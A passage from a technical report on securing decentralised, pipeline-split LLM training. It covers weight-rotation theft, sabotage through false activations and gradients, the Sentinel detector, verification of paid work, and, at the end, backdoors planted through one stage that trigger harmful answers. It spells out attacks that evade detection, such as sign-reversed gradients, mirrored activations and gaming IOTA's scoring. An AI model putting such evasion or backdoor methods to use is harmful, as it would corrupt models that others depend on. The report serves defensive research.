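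Their copies scored about 90% on average on classification tasks. An attacker with the real weights scored 91.1%, and one who fine-tuned the public model scored 62.5%. The attack works because each disguised column still points in nearly its original direction. It wouldn't work directly on UPMs, because orthogonal transforms mix all the columns and a training run that starts from random weights gives the attacker no public model to compare with.

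Zhou and colleagues also designed a stronger disguise that mixes both the rows and the columns. Their existing attack did no better against it, on average, than fine-tuning the public model. They say they did not adapt the attack to the new disguise, so they don't claim that the disguise is secure in general. The same caution applies to Long and colleagues' retraining test, which also lacks an attack designed around the structure of the disguise it tests.

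The best evidence for rotation comes from *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026), which presents ConjFormer, a system designed to hide a user's text from the server that runs the model. The user fine-tunes a public model, rotates its weights with a secret orthogonal matrix, and sends the server the rotated weights and activations. The server can try to find the rotation by aligning these weights with the public ones. The stronger of the two alignment methods tested combined information from every layer, but it became nearly useless as fine-tuning moved the weights away from the public model. By the end of fine-tuning, the correct token was among the attacker's ten best guesses at most 1.3% of the time, compared with 17% to 39% for a simple attack without the rotation.

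This supports the idea that a rotation is harder to undo when the weights also change. But Yukhimchuk and colleagues deliberately used a high learning rate to move the weights far enough. Two copies from late in a training run may differ much less, and copies of a finished model differ only in their transforms. They also point out that rotation leaves the lengths of activations and the distances between them visible, and that an attacker who knows some of the text might do better than their tests suggest. A UPM thief who is also a customer would know some of the text.

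There appears to be no published attack on UPMs themselves so far, and no independent review beyond the one for NeurIPS, which accepted Long and colleagues' paper. Operators who save checkpoints can run the missing tests. The covariance test takes the least compute because it requires no training. The operator runs two different samples of text through the model up to a stage boundary and applies a secret rotation to one set of activations. The operator then estimates the rotation from the covariances and averages, and measures the model's perplexity with the estimate in place.

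## Detecting corrupted activations and gradients

Unlike a thief, who can do all the assigned work correctly, a saboteur has to send false numbers, which a verifier between the stages may be able to recognise. Lu and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this kind of sabotage, in 2024. They fine-tuned published language models in a single pipeline of six machines and made one middle stage malicious. In the forward attack, that stage reversed the sign of every number in its activation. In the backward attack, it sent back random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 instead of the activation gradient. Neither attack requires knowledge of the model or the text.

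The table gives the perplexity of two of the models when the malicious stage attacked with a probability of 0.7.

| Model and text | No attack | Signs reversed | Noise sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, Wikipedia | 30 | 52 | 2,128 |
| OPT-350M, arXiv abstracts | 23 | 1,384 | 1,384 |
| OPT-350M, web text | 41 | 3,578 | 3,584 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, Wikipedia | 40 | 2,504 | 788 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, arXiv abstracts | 35 | 843 | 275 |
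| GPT-2 1.5B, web text | 53 | 3,226 | 2,065 |

Most of these models became useless. Lu and colleagues write that perplexity rose more than 200-fold at this attack rate, but the largest increase in their results is 87-fold. At a probability of 0.3, the damage was inconsistent, and seven of the twelve attacked models outperformed the unattacked ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that the unattacked models had overfitted, or learned the training text too closely, and that occasional corruption reduced the overfitting.

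A single pipeline is also the worst case, because every batch passes through the malicious stage. In the running example, each stage has ten replicas, so one bad node would handle about a tenth of the batches.

### Why robust averaging is not enough

*Backdoor in the Middle*, a post by Gensyn, a company that builds decentralised AI systems, points out that most research on sabotage in distributed training deals with data parallelism. The main defence in data parallelism is robust aggregation, which replaces the average of the weight gradients with a calculation that a few false values can't dominate.

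Krum, a well-known 2017 method, scores each gradient by the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the gradient with the lowest score. Suppose five replicas send weight gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −10, and the organisers allow for one saboteur. The ordinary average is −1.14, which would push the weight in the wrong direction. Krum sums each value's squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, giving 0.02 for 1.0, between 0.05 and 0.13 for the other honest values, and about 240 for −10, so it keeps 1.0.

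This works because all five numbers estimate the same thing, so the replicas can discard four of them and lose little. Activations can't be discarded this way, because the ten replicas of stage 17 send activations for ten different texts and stage 18 needs every one. If stage 18 replaced a suspicious activation with a typical one, the last stage would compare predictions made from one text with the words of another.

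Robust averaging at the later stages wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose one of the ten replicas of stage 5 sends false activations, and each replica of stage 20 processes 20 batches before averaging. With random routing, each replica of stage 20 has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of receiving at least one corrupted batch. Most of the weight gradients at stage 20 would be partly wrong even though every node there is honest, so Krum would have no majority of correct gradients to choose from.

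Corruption also spreads to other stages, which makes the culprit hard to find. A false activation from stage 5 changes the outputs of stages 6 to 32, then the loss, and then the activation gradients sent back through the whole pipeline. A check that compares each stage's output with its usual values would find abnormal numbers from one malicious node and 27 honest ones. A false activation gradient from stage 20 does less damage, since it affects only the 19 stages before it.

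Organisers therefore need to inspect the traffic between stages as well as the averaging step. Snewin lists both as protections that Pluralis' software should eventually have.

### Comparing each signal with a running average

Dolatabadi and colleagues designed Sentinel to inspect that traffic without repeating any node's computation. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of the activations that the replicas send, and another of their activation gradients. After each step it updates the average like this:

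new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × mean of the signals it did not flag

In the main tests, β is 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients. With β = 0.9, signals from more than 22 steps ago make up less than a tenth of the average.

When a new signal arrives, the verifier measures its distance from the running average in four ways:

- the average absolute difference between corresponding numbers (L1)
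- the straight-line distance, adjusted for the size of the signals (normalised L2)
- the sign-flip ratio, or the share of numbers with the opposite sign
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which estimates how far the values in one set would have to move to be distributed like those in the other.

Honest signals also differ from the average because each comes from different text, so the verifier needs an estimate of the normal distance. It keeps the distances from the last 100 steps and finds their median and quartiles. It flags a signal if its distance differs from the median by more than k times the gap between the quartiles. For activations, k starts at 1.5. The verifier raises k if too many recent distances fall outside these limits and lowers it if too few do. In the main tests, it also keeps the limits for activations at least 15% away from the median.

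For example, suppose the running average of the activations is (2, −1, 3, −2), and the recent L1 distances have a median of 0.5 and quartiles of 0.4 and 0.6. With k = 1.5, the verifier accepts distances between 0.2 and 0.8.

| What the node sends | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The correct activation, (2.4, −0.6, 3.8, −1.6) | 0.5 | Accepted |
| Zeros | 2.0 | Flagged |
| The correct activation with its signs reversed | 4.1 | Flagged |
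| The running average itself | 0 | Flagged |
| The correct activation with 0.2 added to each number | 0.7 | Accepted |
| The correct activation mirrored in the average, (1.6, −1.4, 2.2, −2.4) | 0.5 | Accepted |

The running average fails because no real text produces exactly average activations. This measure misses the false signals in the last two rows. Mirroring reverses everything that distinguishes this text from the average text but leaves the distance from the average unchanged.

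A node receives a strike for each flagged signal and is permanently banned after five strikes. If the distance is far outside the limits, the verifier bans the node at once. Strikes expire after a period of good behaviour, so an honest node can have an occasional false alarm without being banned. An attacker could repeatedly send one false batch and then behave until the strike expired. But the verifiers neutralise every batch they flag, so the attacker would achieve little beyond wasting those batches.

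To neutralise a batch, the verifier after stage 17 first warns the later verifiers, which leave the batch out of their averages and don't count it against the honest nodes that process it. The batch continues to the last stage, but during the backward pass each node receives the stored average gradient instead of the real one. If the false signal is an activation gradient, the verifiers make the same substitution for all the earlier stages.

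Lu and colleagues propose skipping the suspect stages instead. When a check based on duplicated computation fails at stage 18, a trusted server bypasses stages 17 and 18 and sends stage 16's output straight to stage 19. Their fine-tuned models ended with lower perplexity than the clean ones, but again this may be because the clean models had overfitted.

### What Sentinel caught and missed

The main tests trained a Llama-style model with 0.6 billion parameters for 5,000 steps. The model was split into 16 stages with eight replicas each, or 128 simulated nodes. In each stage open to attack, two of the eight nodes were malicious, and about a quarter of the malicious nodes attacked at a time. The table shows the final loss on unseen web text, which was 3.82 without an attack.

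| Corruption | Signal | Loss without Sentinel | Loss with Sentinel | Attackers caught | Average steps to a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Activations | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% | 6.5 |
| Random numbers | Activations | 7.78 | 3.83 | 100% | 6.5 |
| All signs reversed | Activations | 4.11 | 3.82 | 100% | 6.4 |
| Signal from 100 steps earlier | Activations | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% | 13.2 |
| Offset added | Activations | 3.89 | 3.83 | 92% | 14.6 |
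| Zeros | Gradients | 3.94 | 3.83 | 100% | 6.4 |
| Random numbers | Gradients | 9.60 | 3.82 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Signal from 100 steps earlier | Gradients | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100% | 7.3 |
| Noise meant to blend in (99% setting) | Gradients | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79% | 211 |
| All signs reversed | Gradients | 3.89 | 3.89 | None | Never |
| Random signs reversed (1% setting) | Gradients | 3.98 | 3.99 | None | Never |

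Zeroed activations do the most damage. A model has a loss of 11.76 when it assigns equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, so the model had lost everything it had learned. Sentinel caught every node that sent zeros, taking little more than the five steps needed for five strikes. It also stopped both of Lu and colleagues' attacks, and after one step it banned nodes that sent random gradients. Real activation gradients are tiny, so random numbers with a variance of 1 would stand out immediately.

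Sentinel never caught a node that reversed the signs of all its gradients, on any of the three datasets tested. The likely reason is that gradients from different texts point in different directions and nearly cancel, which leaves a running average m close to zero. For a gradient g, reversing the signs changes the squared distance from the average by

‖−g − m‖² − ‖g − m‖² = 4 g·m

which is close to zero when m is. Reversing the signs is then almost the same as mirroring the gradient in the average. Activations have averages well away from zero, so reversing their signs moves them a long way.

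These undetected attacks did much less damage than zeroed activations, but the damage wasn't trivial, although Dolatabadi and colleagues call it negligible. Reversed gradients raised the final loss by between 0.07 and 0.17, while the loss varied by less than 0.01 when they repeated two of the activation attacks with five random seeds. Without an attack, their 1.2-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 3.72, about 0.1 lower than the model with half as many parameters, so an undetected saboteur could cancel the benefit of doubling the model's size.

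Sentinel can also ban honest nodes. When attackers reversed random gradient signs at the 1% setting on a second dataset, Sentinel caught one in six attackers, and only about one in eight of the nodes it banned was malicious.

In a harder test, three of the eight nodes in each open stage were malicious, and each used a randomly chosen corruption. Sentinel caught 92% of the malicious nodes on the main dataset, and 84% of its bans were correct. That means it banned 36 of the 39 malicious nodes and seven of the 65 honest nodes in those stages. The final loss was 3.83, almost the same as without an attack.

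Dolatabadi and colleagues also tried removing parts of the detector. When they removed the history in a test where all the attackers sent old activations, the verifier compared each signal only with the current average. Over three-quarters of its bans then hit honest nodes, and the loss rose to 6.25. Using only one of the four distances at a time in the mixed test also made the results worse. The normalised L2 distance alone caught 75% of the attackers, but the loss still rose to 10.27, which can happen when the few attackers who remain are the most destructive.

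Adding Krum, or a related method called Bulyan, to the averaging step raised the loss on another dataset slightly, from 3.83 to 3.87 and 3.88 respectively. This shows that the two kinds of defence can run together. But the attackers in this test falsified only activations and activation gradients, so the test doesn't show whether the combination would stop an attacker who also falsified weight gradients.

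### Larger models and longer runs

The largest test used a model with 4 billion parameters on 176 simulated nodes. Sentinel caught only 69% of the attackers, although 95% of its bans were correct. The loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. The model processed about 490 million tokens, or roughly one for every eight parameters, so these results are evidence only about the start of a training run.

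Sentinel's performance also depends on its settings, which Dolatabadi and colleagues adjusted for several configurations in preliminary experiments. With a 1.2-billion-parameter model, for which they tuned the detector less thoroughly, it never caught nodes that added an offset to their activations or gradients. With 256 nodes, it caught about a quarter of those that added an offset to their activations. Organisers of a real run can tune the detector only against attacks they have thought of.

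Dolatabadi and colleagues also trained two smaller models for 30,000 steps, with half the nodes in each open stage malicious but only one attacking at a time. The 0.6-billion-parameter model processed about 3 billion tokens, and its final loss was at most 0.01 higher than without attacks. For the other model, with about 0.28 billion parameters, the final loss was 0.02 to 0.10 higher. Half of the successful detections took five steps or fewer, but the average ranged from 44 to 320 steps because a few attackers went undetected for much longer.

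### Attackers who coordinate or know the method

Attackers are harder to catch when several act together. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested this by making three of the eight nodes in each stage malicious and having them add noise meant to blend in with the activations. Sentinel remained effective as long as no more than 60% of the attackers were active at once. Above that, it flagged many more honest nodes.

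The verifier clears all flags when more than half of a stage's nodes look abnormal. This rule may add to the problem, because the verifier then includes those nodes' signals in the running average it uses as the baseline for normal behavior. In a stage with eight nodes, three attackers and two honest nodes flagged by mistake are enough to trigger the rule and let the attackers' false signals into the baseline.

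Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how Sentinel works. The attacker keeps a running average of its own signals, takes the value from 22 steps earlier for activations or 11 for gradients, moves it slightly towards a chosen target and adds a little noise. Without Sentinel, this raised the loss to about 7.78. Sentinel detected every attacking node, and the loss stayed at 3.84 for activations and 3.82 for gradients.

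They attribute this result to the attacker's average covering only part of the traffic. The two-sided limits probably also help, since a signal built from an average is closer to the average than real text would be. This attacker knows the method but uses that knowledge poorly. It discards the correct activation, which makes the attack very destructive but also very visible. A more careful attacker would compute the correct activation first, estimate its four distances and change it only as much as the limits allow.

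The mirrored activation in the earlier example is one candidate. An attacker can estimate the running average from the node's own output, and mirroring an activation around that average leaves its L1 and L2 distances from it unchanged, however large the alteration. The sliced Wasserstein distance or the sign-flip ratio might still reveal it. Dolatabadi and colleagues didn't test this attack on activations, so anyone planning to rely on Sentinel should test it themselves.

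### Running Sentinel across real machines

The tests so far simulated all the nodes on a few servers. Dolatabadi and colleagues also ran Sentinel in a SWARM network of 128 separate cloud machines, with 32 trainer nodes acting as verifiers. Three of the eight nodes in each open stage were malicious. Sentinel detected 75% of them when they attacked only gradients, and 67% when they attacked both gradients and activations. It banned no honest nodes. Training did not collapse, as it had without verification, but the run lasted only 2,500 steps.

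Each trainer sees only the batches it routes, so it keeps its own running averages. The trainers share strikes through a distributed hash table, a directory spread across many machines. The first trainer to see that a node has too many strikes bans it for everyone. Snewin describes such a table in Node0, where ordinary nodes use it to find each other and report their state. Organisers who store strikes there have to make sure only trainers can write them, or a malicious node could get its honest neighbours banned.

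Random routing makes an undetected attacker more harmful. In a fixed pipeline, the false signals always reach the same nodes, but in SWARM any trainer may use the attacker's node and include its signals in a running average. If many trainers do this, they may start to flag all the honest nodes in that stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that the limits need careful calibration for this reason. They also found that replacing suspect gradients with zeros, so that the batch contributed nothing to the update, worked better in SWARM than replacing them with stored averages.

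Detection can work on compressed activations, but compression may hide some attacks. In a simulated network that compressed activations 25-fold, Sentinel inspected the compressed versions and caught every node that sent zeros or random numbers. It never caught nodes that added random offsets to their activations, and the loss in that test was 4.32, compared with about 4.25 in most of the others. Pluralis' live system compresses signals up to 100-fold, and no published test covers that level.

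The lack of trainers is the greater obstacle to using Sentinel there. Sending the traffic through verifiers would add a second transfer to every hop. Each node could instead check what it receives, but a malicious node could then falsely report its honest neighbours.

### Whether undetected attacks are harmless

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that an attack too weak for Sentinel to detect is also too weak to do much harm. They support this with a three-step theorem that connects the detection limit to the progress of training.

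Suppose malicious nodes make up a share γ of a stage and each changes its signal by at most ε. Let τ be the limit above which the verifier flags a node, and let K be the most that the measured distance can change per unit of change in the signal. Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that an undetected attacker must satisfy

ε ≤ τ / (K(1 + γ))

Next, they calculate that attackers within this limit can change the stage's average weight gradient by at most

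ζ = γGτ / (K(1 + γ))

where G measures how much the later stages can amplify a small change. Finally, they show that over T steps

average of ‖∇F‖² ≤ (F₀ − F*)/(αT) + (Cζ² + Dσ²)/α

Here F is the loss, F₀ its starting value and F* a value it can't go below. ∇F is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, σ² is the noise from processing a random sample of text, and α, C and D depend on the optimiser's settings. As training continues, the first term shrinks to zero but the second remains. Training therefore approaches a point where the loss is nearly flat, and the remaining slope depends on ζ.

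The first step of the proof shows that a change of at most τ/(K(1 + γ)) goes undetected, but the theorem depends on the converse, that the verifier detects every larger change. The converse doesn't follow, because a large change can leave the distance from the average almost the same. Reversing the signs of a gradient changes it by twice its own length, and Sentinel never detected this. The tests may still show that most undetected attacks are mild, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

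Even without the gap, the bound could be too loose to be useful. G includes the product of the largest amplifications at all later stages. If every stage in a 32-stage model could amplify a change by 1.2 times, that product would be about 237 for an attack at stage 2. At 1.5 times, it would be nearly 200,000. The theorem also assumes fixed limits and a simpler optimiser, whereas Sentinel adjusts its limits during training and was tested with AdamW.

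The theorem's most important limitation is that it covers convergence, not what the model learns. A model at a flat point in the loss can be good, mediocre or backdoored, and Ersoy and colleagues planted a backdoor from a single stage. An attacker who altered the activations only for texts about one company or one medicine would barely change the average loss, and might stay within limits that the verifier sets for all texts together. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that Sentinel may not detect every kind of attack.

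Small effects could also build up in a longer run. The main tests processed less than one token per parameter, while Pluralis-8B processed roughly 60. The 30,000-step tests are reassuring about occasional attacks by one node at a time, but they don't cover a group of nodes reversing their gradients throughout a full training run. The second term of the bound doesn't shrink with more training, so the theorem doesn't imply that the model would recover while such an attack continued.

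### Starting with honest nodes only

Dolatabadi and colleagues varied the length of the warm-up, when only honest nodes take part. With a short warm-up, the verifiers still caught most attackers but also banned many honest nodes. Activations change quickly at the start of training, and the limits became reliable only after about 1,000 steps.

At Pluralis-8B's pace of about 50 seconds a step, a 1,000-step warm-up takes 14 hours with all ten replicas. If the organisers can afford only one replica of each stage and keep the batch size the same, it takes nearly six days. They need enough hardware to hold the whole model, though not enough to train it quickly. The warm-up could be a large part of a fine-tuning job, since some of Lu and colleagues' runs lasted only about 3,000 steps.

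An attacker who joins during the warm-up can do more harm than one who joins later, because the verifiers learn to treat the attacker's false signals as normal. A gatekeeper's check on identities or software isn't enough during the warm-up. The organisers should run the nodes used in this period themselves or know who does.

Dolatabadi and colleagues recommend keeping at least one trusted node in each stage after the public joins, so that training can continue if the volunteers leave. These nodes could also make detection more reliable. If the verifiers calculated their running averages only from the trusted nodes, attackers couldn't shift the averages, even with a majority in a stage. An average based on one node would be noisier than one from eight or ten, so the organisers would have to allow wider limits or average over more steps. They would still need another way to detect reversed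 gradients, because an accurate average close to zero doesn't reveal them either.

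## Checking that participants did the work they are paid for

Sentinel checks for abnormal results, but a free rider, who wants a run's rewards without doing the work, has an incentive to send results that look normal. The most direct way to catch a free rider is to repeat some of the work and compare the results.

### Ways to earn without working

Dolatabadi and colleagues distinguish free riding, or contributing as little as possible, from falsifying the record of a contribution. In a split run, a participant can do either in several ways:

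- Sending zeros or a stored result from an earlier batch, which takes almost no computation.
- Skipping the weight gradients, which never leave the node. In Agora, where a node runs the forward pass twice, this saves about a quarter of the computation. The node can still pick up the other replicas' progress when they average their weights.
- Idling until training is nearly over, if everyone who takes part gets the final model or an equal share.
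- Computing a result once and submitting it under two identities, if the organisers happen to send both the same batch.
- Overstating the amount of work done.

Overstating completed work can also damage the model. According to Avraham and colleagues, the replicas of a stage in Pluralis-8B updated their weights once their self-reported sample counts added up to 2,048. If one of ten replicas does no work but reports 1,024 samples, the other nine process only 1,024 between them before the update, half the intended amount, and the idle replica's weights make up half of the next average. Trainers route every batch, so they could count the samples instead of relying on the replicas' reports.

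In data-parallel runs, a validator can measure how useful a contribution is. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes Gauntlet, in which a validator applies a participant's update to the model and measures how much the loss falls. The validator compares the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text, which helps expose anyone who copied an update. This testing is slow even for small models. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) reports that validators could evaluate five participants per round in a run with 1.2 billion parameters. The method also requires a copy of the whole model, so to test an update to stage 17, a validator would have to run text through the other 31 stages as well.

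### Repeating every computation

In Lu and colleagues' scheme, each stage repeats the work of the one before it. The node at stage 17, for example, holds a copy of stage 16's layers as well as its own. Stage 16 sends stage 17 an output and the input that supposedly produced it, and stage 17 runs that input through its copy to see whether the output matches. Stage 16 could still invent an input and process it correctly, so stage 15 also sends its output directly to stage 17, which checks that it matches the input stage 16 sent.

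If a check fails, stage 17 may have raised a false alarm, stage 16 may have sent false numbers, or stage 15 may have sent different numbers to its two recipients. Lu and colleagues rule out the last possibility by relaying everything through a trusted server. The server can't determine whether stage 16 or stage 17 is at fault, so it bypasses both. It also freezes any layer whose other copy is in a bypassed stage, because the two copies would otherwise stop matching. In tests, this approach usually gave a lower loss than restarting each attacked iteration. But a malicious node could raise false alarms to get an honest neighbour bypassed, which would cost the neighbour money if participants are paid by the batch.

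Lu and colleagues say the scheme detects every attack, but they support this with a logical argument and didn't test the detector separately. The argument assumes a single malicious stage. If one attacker owns both the node that sends a false result and the node that checks it, no alarm is raised. With random routing in the running example, this would be possible for about 0.3% of batches.

Duplicating the work slows training. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a throughput of 6,483 tokens per second with duplication, compared with 12,966 for Sentinel. They probably calculated the first figure instead of measuring it, since it is exactly half the second and they describe the comparison as conceptual. Duplication also makes theft easier, because each node has to store two stages. The attacker with ten nodes would have an even chance of collecting the whole model after about 19 reassignments instead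 of 38.

Averaging takes much less computation than training, so duplicating it is more practical. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* describes dividing a stage's weights into one piece for every pair of replicas, so ten replicas need 45 pieces. The two members of each pair each average the pair's piece independently. If a node falsifies its averages, its results differ from those of all its honest partners, which makes it easy to identify. The comparison verifies the averaging but not the weights that go into it. In Pluralis-8B, only the company's own nodes calculated averages, so this check was unnecessary.

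### Repeating a random sample

Spot checks cost less because the checker repeats only some batches. If a node cheats on a share c of its batches and the checker repeats a random share r, then over n batches

chance of catching the node = 1 − (1 − cr)ⁿ

The table shows the results for a node that cheats on 10% of its batches.

| Share rechecked | Caught within 100 batches | Caught within 1,000 batches | False batches accepted first, on average |
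|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99 |
| 5% | 39% | 99.3% | 19 |
| 20% | 87% | Almost certain | 4 |

The last column doesn't depend on how often the node cheats. A node that cheats less often lasts longer but gets away with the same number of false batches.

Spot checks backed by a deposit can fairly easily make cheating unprofitable. If 5% of batches are rechecked, a participant who submits a false batch has a 95% chance of gaining at most one batch's pay and a 5% chance of losing their deposit. If the deposit is worth more than 19 batches' pay, a cheater would lose money on average. At Pluralis-8B's pace, with ten equally fast replicas, a node would earn that much in about five seconds. Spot checks deter saboteurs less than free riders, because a saboteur may be willing to lose the deposit.

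The checker also needs the same weights as the node it is checking. In Pluralis-8B, each replica's weights differed slightly from the others', so one replica of a stage couldn't exactly reproduce another's results. In IOTA's original design, a validator copies a randomly chosen node's weights when all the replicas synchronise, then repeats everything the node does until the next synchronisation. The node's owner doesn't know when this is happening. Because the validator repeats the weight updates, it can also catch a node that skips computing its weight gradients.

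That design paid nodes for the backward passes they completed while a validator was watching, and each score expired after a fixed time. An honest node could therefore have no score because no validator had watched it recently. If validators watch one node in 20 each period and a score lasts for 20 periods, about 36% of honest nodes have no current score at any moment. The primer's simulations suggested that the network would need to synchronise several times an hour to keep rewards stable while still letting scores expire within ten hours.

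### When discovery comes too late

Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random checks because some attacks can damage training within a few steps. The objection is serious in their experiments, where each node sends one activation per step. Rechecking 5% of results would take 20 steps on average to catch a node that always cheats.

Checking only a small share of the work is less of a problem when nodes handle many small batches. A replica in Pluralis-8B that did a tenth of its stage's work would have processed about 205 sequences per step, each sent separately. If it faked them all, checking a random 5% would miss every fake in about one step out of 37,000. If it faked one in ten, the check would have a 64% chance of catching it within the step. But the checker has to finish before the stages update their weights, or the false results will already have affected the model.

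After the update, removing the node doesn't undo the damage to honest nodes' weights. The organisers can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but if they save one every 500 steps, as in Pluralis-8B, they could lose almost seven hours of everyone's work.

Organisers who discover cheating late can still withhold payment if they haven't released the money. Once a cheat has withdrawn the money and abandoned the identity, a ban achieves little unless new identities are hard to get.

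### Distinguishing cheating from rounding

Two honest nodes can get different results from the same weights and text. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, and does so again after adding the other 0.4. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. GPUs divide long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU models divide them differently.

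One solution is to accept small differences. IOTA's original validators compared results by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A threshold of 0.99 would allow an error about one-seventh the size of the activation. Cosine similarity also ignores size, so an activation multiplied by ten would still get a perfect score.

A loose tolerance can also let participants do less work than they are paid for. They could save compute by using less precise arithmetic, or perhaps by skipping one of a stage's layers, since each layer only adds a correction to its input. Before setting the tolerance, organisers should measure how much these shortcuts change the result and compare that with the normal differences between GPUs.

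The alternative is to make honest participants' results identical. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a library that does this by fixing the order of additions. When RepOps multiplies two matrices, the GPU can still calculate different entries in parallel, but it adds the products within each entry in a set order. The table shows how much slower this is than ordinary software.

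| GPU and model | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|
| T4 (16 GB), Llama 1B | 218% | 374% |
| A100 (40 GB), Llama 1B | 58% | 67% |
| A100 (80 GB), Llama 8B | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower and uses more memory than the 16-bit formats common in training. It also assumes that each copy of the computation runs on one GPU, and Arun and colleagues leave pipeline parallelism to future work. The one-GPU assumption may not be much of a problem, because a pipeline stage usually fits on one GPU. But a checker would also have to add up the weight gradients in the same order as the node it is checking. Agora's nodes merge waiting sequences into batches whose size depends on the GPU's memory and on when the sequences arrive, so each node would have to record how it grouped them.

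### Finding the first wrong operation

If honest machines always get identical results from the same computation, a referee can settle a dispute without repeating the whole job. In Verde, a system by Arun and colleagues, at least two providers do the same work. If their answers differ, the referee finds the first point where they diverged.

The referee compares hashes, short fingerprints that change if any number in the data changes. Suppose two providers disagree about the result of 8,000 training steps:

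1. Each sends hashes of 20 checkpoints, taken 400 steps apart. They agree at step 2,400 and disagree at step 2,800.
2. Both rerun those 400 steps and send a hash every 20 steps. They now agree at step 2,560 and disagree at step 2,580.
3. They rerun those 20 steps and find that they first differ at step 2,573.
4. They send hashes for every operation in that step, such as each matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first one that differs.

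The providers rerun only about 5% of the job. If they disagree about which operation comes next or what its inputs are, the referee can settle the dispute using the model's description and the earlier hashes. If they agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee repeats that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The referee accepts the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest. If all of them are dishonest, it may accept a false result, and if they all submit the same one, no dispute arises. In the running example, if the organisers choose two nodes at random, the attacker has about a 1 in 11,100 chance of owning both.

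Verde requires at least twice the computation. With RepOps, it requires more than three times as much, assuming the overhead of training the smaller Llama model on an A100. In a split run, somebody would also have to store the inputs to each stage until the dispute period ended. Even with Agora's hundredfold compression, the activations and gradients a node receives would take up about half a terabyte a day. Verde is therefore better suited to settling payment disputes than to protecting a run in progress.

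### How IOTA pays its contributors

The network's rules have changed since the original design. According to Macrocosmos' undated guide *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking*, validators now check whether a node's activations are consistent over time, agree with those of other nodes on the same layer, and have the expected structure. They also look for repetition that suggests faked work. These tests are more like Sentinel's statistical monitoring than like recomputation.

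Scores accumulate over about a day. A node's share of Bittensor's newly issued tokens is then proportional to

(node's score / total score in the run) × (1 − share burned) × run's allocation

For example, if a run has half of the network's allocation and burns 20% of its rewards, a node with 2% of the run's score gets 0.8% of the network's allocation. Splitting the same work among several identities doesn't increase the total reward.

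Validators score only the forward pass, so these rules give no direct reward for computing gradients correctly. A node that skipped computing its weight gradients but kept updating from the other replicas' averages might earn almost a full score.

Participants might also be able to exploit the rules for removing nodes. Depending on the run, the network removes no nodes for poor performance, every node below a set score, or a fixed number of the lowest-scoring nodes in each layer. Under the last rule, a participant could add idle nodes that score lowest and are removed instead of a mediocre node that earns money. The network can't remove new nodes for low scores while they are still downloading weights and catching up. However, operators can manually remove a node at any time or ban all of a participant's nodes at once.

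*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* also proposes CLASP, a method that scores nodes by the loss of the batches they handle. Because batches take random routes, a node that does poor work will have a higher average loss than its peers. The test simulated 25 nodes and assumed each cheat raised the loss by 10%, so it provides little evidence about cheats who do less damage. CLASP also assumes that nodes in different layers don't coordinate and that nobody falsifies the reported losses. Macrocosmos left CLASP out of the first release.

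There appears to be no detailed public account of anyone gaming IOTA's scores, although Cruz partly blamed adversarial attacks for the collapse of its first run. In the network's previous competition, participants trained whole models separately and the winner took all the rewards, which was known to encourage them to hoard their models.

### Proofs and secure hardware

With some methods, a verifier can look for evidence of honest training without repeating the whole run. Arun and colleagues describe one, Proof-of-Learning, in which a trainer saves checkpoints and the verifier repeats the stretches where the weights changed most. They warn that such methods offer no rigorous guarantee and that researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on them.

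A node can produce a short cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed program, and anyone can check the proof quickly without trusting the node or repeating the work. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work itself. They cite 2024 systems that, for a model with 125 million parameters, needed more than a minute to prove one forward pass and about 15 minutes to prove one training step.

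At that rate, proving one second of computation would take almost three hours. Proving one batch in 10,000 would double the computation in a run, while repeating that batch instead would add only 0.01%. Newer systems may be faster, but they would have to be thousands of times faster to compete with spot checks. Proofs make more sense where nobody trusts anyone else to do the checking.

Secure hardware takes much less computation. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. In a process called remote attestation, the chip signs a statement identifying the program running there. This would be stronger than Agora's software check at admission, because the owner couldn't simply change the program afterwards.

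The main drawback is the hardware required, since Nvidia introduced this protection for datacentre GPUs with the H100 and volunteers mostly have gaming cards without it. At the prices Cruz gives, a B200, which has the feature, rents for about $6.25 an hour, five times as much as an A100. The B200 is much faster, so the cost per batch needn't be higher, but requiring one would exclude most volunteers. The protection also has to withstand an owner who can open the machine and tamper with it for as long as they like. Even if it does, attestation confirms only that the node ran the right program, and that program can still receive false activations from a node without such protection.

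## Finding hidden behaviour planted through one stage

A node can do all its assigned work correctly and still make a small extra change to its stage's weights. In April 2026, Ersoy and colleagues showed that such a change can plant a backdoor in the whole model. They made a fine-tuned model answer harmful requests, but only when the request contained a chosen trigger word.

### Changing one stage in the middle

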